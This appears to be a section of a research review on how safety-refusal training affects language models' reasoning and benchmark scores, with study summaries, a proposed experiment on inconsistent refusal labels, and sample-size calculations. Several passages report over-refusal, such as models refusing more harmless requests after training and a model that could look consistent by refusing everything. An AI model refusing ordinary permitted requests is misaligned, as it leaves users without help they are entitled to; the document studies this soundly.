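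Each model then answered fewer harmless questions containing its chosen word, with drops ranging from 6 percentage points for "kill" to 24 for "money". Most other categories were hardly affected, as Kim and Kim conclude, but answers to harmless questions about money also fell from 60% to 42% in all four models trained on a different word. With 50 questions per word, that is nine fewer answers per model. The extra refusals were therefore mostly limited to the chosen word, but this test did not cover mathematics.

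Fixed wording made Llama answer fewer harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, even when the wording had nothing to do with refusing. Starting every reason with "Thank you for asking!" reduced the share it answered from 65% to 45%. Replacing the single stock refusal with 15 differently worded ones raised the share from 40% to 55%. Data from many annotators usually has more varied wording than data made from a template, so messier data could do less harm in this respect.

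### Training method and settings

Kim and colleagues also compared training methods on the same even mix of harmful and harmless prompts. Their method, TARS, uses reinforcement learning and has the model reason before it answers. The scores are percentages.

| Training | GPQA | MATH-500 | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.2 | 61.0 | 35.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 29.6 | 10.0 | 19.0 |
| DPO | 29.0 | 8.0 | 19.5 |
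| Reinforcement learning with reasoning (TARS) | 34.0 | 69.0 | 33.2 |
| Reinforcement learning without reasoning | 30.2 | 80.0 | 38.9 |

Models trained on the same prompts for the same purpose scored up to 72 points apart on MATH-500. Reinforcement learning itself may not explain the gap, because Kim and colleagues used a learning rate 300 times higher for supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and trained those models on text written by DeepSeek-R1. The larger steps or the unfamiliar text could account for the collapse in those models' scores. Half of the prompts were harmless, but including them didn't prevent the collapse.

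Reinforcement learning doesn't always preserve more ability than supervised training. In *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) taught models to draft a summary of their answer, check it against a safety policy, and then answer or refuse. They averaged scores on MATH-500, MMLU and HumanEval, a coding test. Supervised training on about 80,000 such examples lowered the average from 61.9 to 59.8 for Llama and from 78.0 to 75.5 for Qwen. Reinforcement learning lowered it to 57.6 for Llama and 76.1 for Qwen. Supervised training on WildJailbreak, which has 262,000 examples without the checking step, lowered the averages further, to 54.5 for Llama and 72.1 for Qwen.

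The amount of safety data made little difference in this study. Qwen averaged 76% or 77% with 1,000, 5,000 or 80,000 examples, and 72% with 100. Training on the smaller sets ran for 15 passes instead of two, so repetition may have caused some of the loss. With DirectRefusal, larger samples did much more harm. Adding examples that include careful reasoning may do far less harm than adding more copies of a one-line refusal.

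While preparing their data, Cao and colleagues deleted examples in which the safety analysis contradicted its own verdict. In some, the analysis found no policy violation but still concluded that the answer was unsafe. Such examples are the most likely to harm reasoning, because they train a model to reach conclusions that don't follow. The main results all come from the filtered data. Training one copy of the model on data that includes the deleted examples, and another on the same number of clean examples, would directly test whether contradictory reasoning causes the loss.

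Son and colleagues found that teaching safety refusals before knowledge refusals substantially reduced general ability, while the reverse order preserved it. Two developers with equally inconsistent rules could therefore see very different effects on general ability if they taught the refusals in different orders.

### Training for consistency

If inconsistency harms reasoning, training a model to be more consistent might improve its reasoning. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) included a reward for agreement between a model's safety reasoning and its final answer. Removing this reward from the training of a 7-billion-parameter model lowered its score on a test of safe reasoning from 78 to 48. It also lowered MATH-500 by 1.3 points and LiveCodeBench by 3.6, which is about six problems on each test. Removing the reward for avoiding malicious content instead lowered MATH-500 by 2.5 points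 and slightly raised LiveCodeBench. The agreement reward therefore mattered a great deal for safety, but the evidence that it helped mathematics or code is very weak.

In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct so that its stated refusal rules and its behaviour would match. The model described how it handled a type of request, such as requests for hate speech, and separately responded to a request of that type. A panel of AI judges scored whether the response followed the stated rule, and reinforcement learning raised the score. The training could change the rule, the behaviour, or both.

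Changing the rules made them much better at predicting what Llama refuses. When another model used them to write new requests that Llama should refuse, Llama refused 92% of these, up from 36% before the change. Changing the behaviour cut the success rate of harmful requests from 15% to 0.5%, but raised refusals of ordinary chat requests from 1% to 10%. Pres and colleagues had to add a penalty for needless refusals, because a model can be perfectly consistent by saying that it refuses everything and then doing so.

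They checked general ability only with 200 MMLU questions, and every version scored within about two points of the original 62%. If the answers are independent, the difference between two such scores has a standard error of almost five points, so the test could have missed a real change of several points. They did not test mathematics or code. The experiment also removed a mismatch between a model's words and its actions, which is different from removing contradictory labels from training data.

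### An experiment that would isolate inconsistency

A fair test would use the same questions and the same possible responses throughout, and vary only which response goes with which question. A researcher could choose 40 medicines, half prescription-only and half over-the-counter, and write 25 questions about each in two wordings, for 2,000 prompts. Before any training, the model would write an answer and a refusal to every prompt, in varied wording and at about the same length. The researcher would then build five training sets.

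| Training set | Prompts that get a refusal |
|---|---|
| No refusals | None |
| Consistent rule | All questions about the 20 prescription-only medicines |
| Arbitrary rule | All questions about 20 medicines drawn by lot |
| Contradictory labels | One wording of every question, drawn by lot |
| Arbitrary rule with a reason | The same as for the arbitrary rule |

In the last set, every refusal would state that the company has agreed to send questions about this medicine to the manufacturer's helpline. In the other sets, refusals would contain an equally long sentence that gives no reason. Four of the sets would have 1,000 refusals and 1,000 answers each, with nearly the same number of tokens and text from the same source. The set without refusals would be the baseline for measuring any loss from refusal training as a whole.

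The researcher could also create intermediate versions by swapping 10% or 25% of the labels under the consistent rule, with equal numbers in each direction so that half the responses remain refusals. If contradictions cause a loss, the loss should grow as the share of swapped labels rises towards 50%. A steady increase would be less likely to be due to chance than a single difference between two models.

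All versions should start from the same model and use the same learning rate, number of steps and training method. Training should make few passes over the data, because a model that sees the contradictory examples many times can memorise which wording gets the refusal. The experiment is worth repeating with chains of thought that argue for each verdict, since contradictions seem most likely to affect mathematics in that setting. A further run should mix in mathematics problems to test whether practice prevents any loss.

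The tests should include mathematics, science and code, with separate counts of refusals, unfinished answers and wrong answers. Word problems rewritten to mention the refused medicines would reveal a loss that appears only when those medicines come up. Harmless requests that resemble the refused ones would measure over-refusal, and questions about values and conduct would show whether the model's character had changed. The four views predict different results on these tests.

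| View | Unrelated reasoning | Near the refused medicines | Effect of adding a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training costs ability | Equal losses in all four sets with refusals | No special loss | None |
| Conflicting signals interfere | Largest loss with contradictory labels, less with practice in mathematics | Larger loss than elsewhere | Little |
| Models store exceptions | No extra loss from an arbitrary rule | Refusals follow the rule, reasoning intact | Little |
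| Models infer a character | Loss only if the character is careless | Largest changes in conduct | Smaller changes in conduct and any loss |

The prediction for interference is less certain than the table suggests, because evenly split labels require a smaller change in the model's behaviour than consistent ones and might do less damage. If they did, measuring how far the weights moved in each version would help explain why. There is no clear prediction for contradictory labels under the third view.

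### How many questions and how many training runs

The fall from 40% to 30% on AIME 2024 that Huang and colleagues reported after SafeChain training means three fewer correct answers out of 30. If the answers are independent, the standard error of this difference is

√(0.4 × 0.6/30 + 0.3 × 0.7/30) ≈ 0.12

or 12 percentage points, which is more than the fall itself. Their result on MATH-500 is stronger. The fall from 91.6% to 87.4% is 21 problems, or about 2.2 standard errors. The collapse to 48.8% after DirectRefusal is far too large for chance in the choice of questions to explain.

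An effect of inconsistency alone might be only a point or two. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from accuracy p₁ to accuracy p₂ at the 5% significance level, a researcher needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

questions for each model. For a fall from 60% to 58%, this is 7.84 × 0.4836 / 0.0004, or roughly 9,500. MATH-500 and GSM8K together have 1,819.

Giving both models the same questions reduces the number, because many questions are easy or hard for both. Let c be the share of questions that exactly one of the two models answers correctly, and let δ be the difference in accuracy. The number needed is then about

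n = 7.84 × (c − δ²) / δ²

Detecting a two-point fall takes about 2,000 questions if the models differ on 10% of them, and about 3,900 if they differ on 20%. If the models' answers are unrelated, c is about 0.48 and the formula gives 9,500 again.

Even a million test questions could only show that two particular models differ. Training the same model again with the examples in another order gives a slightly different model. Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, studied this variation in three 7-billion-parameter models trained with DPO. Pollanen measured the difference in log-probability between right and wrong answers to a few short problems. This margin is positive when the right answer is more probable. At some settings, repeated runs of Mistral-7B gave logic margins with opposite signs. The variance between five runs was 27 times as large for Mistral as for LLaMA-2-7B, so the number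 of runs a researcher needs depends heavily on the model.

In another test, Pollanen trained Mistral for 200 steps at one value of β, the setting that controls how strongly DPO ties a model to its starting point. Other copies trained for 200 steps at twice that value before doing the same 200 steps. The average logic margin over five runs was +0.29 for the copies trained only at the final value and −0.12 for those that started at the higher one. Pollanen interprets this as lasting damage from the earlier setting, but the second group also had twice as much training. Copies trained for 400 steps at the final value would have made a fairer comparison. The logic measure has only three problems, so the study is better evidence that training runs can vary than it is of the amount of variation on a full benchmark.

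*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* also hints at large variation. Reasoning accuracy after training on 600 original DirectRefusal examples was 16.4% in one series of tests and 29.0% in another. If both figures describe the same setting, as they seem to, the gap of almost 13 points is larger than most of the effects that researchers might attribute to inconsistency.

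Let s be the standard deviation of scores between runs. With enough questions to make the other errors negligible, the number of runs needed for each training set is about

R = 2 × 7.84 × (s/δ)²

For a two-point effect, the formula gives 4 runs if s is one point, 16 if it is two, and 35 if it is three. It slightly underestimates the number needed when there are few runs, because the researcher also has to estimate s, so 6 and 17 would be safer for the first two cases. Most refusal-training studies that report a loss describe a single run of each version.

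Five training sets allow ten pairwise comparisons, and testing all of them would make a false positive likely. The researcher should choose a few in advance, such as contradictory labels against the consistent rule, the arbitrary rule against the consistent rule, and the arbitrary rule with a reason against the same rule without one. Correcting for three comparisons raises the required number of runs by about a third.

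Finding no difference would be informative if the experiment were large enough. With 17 runs per set and a standard deviation of two points, the 95% interval for a difference would be about 1.4 points either side, so a result near zero would rule out all but a very small effect. Huang and colleagues needed 10 to 15 minutes on eight processors to train on 1,000 examples. At that speed, 85 runs on 2,000 examples each would take 28 to 43 hours, and generating the answers to the test questions would probably take longer than the training.
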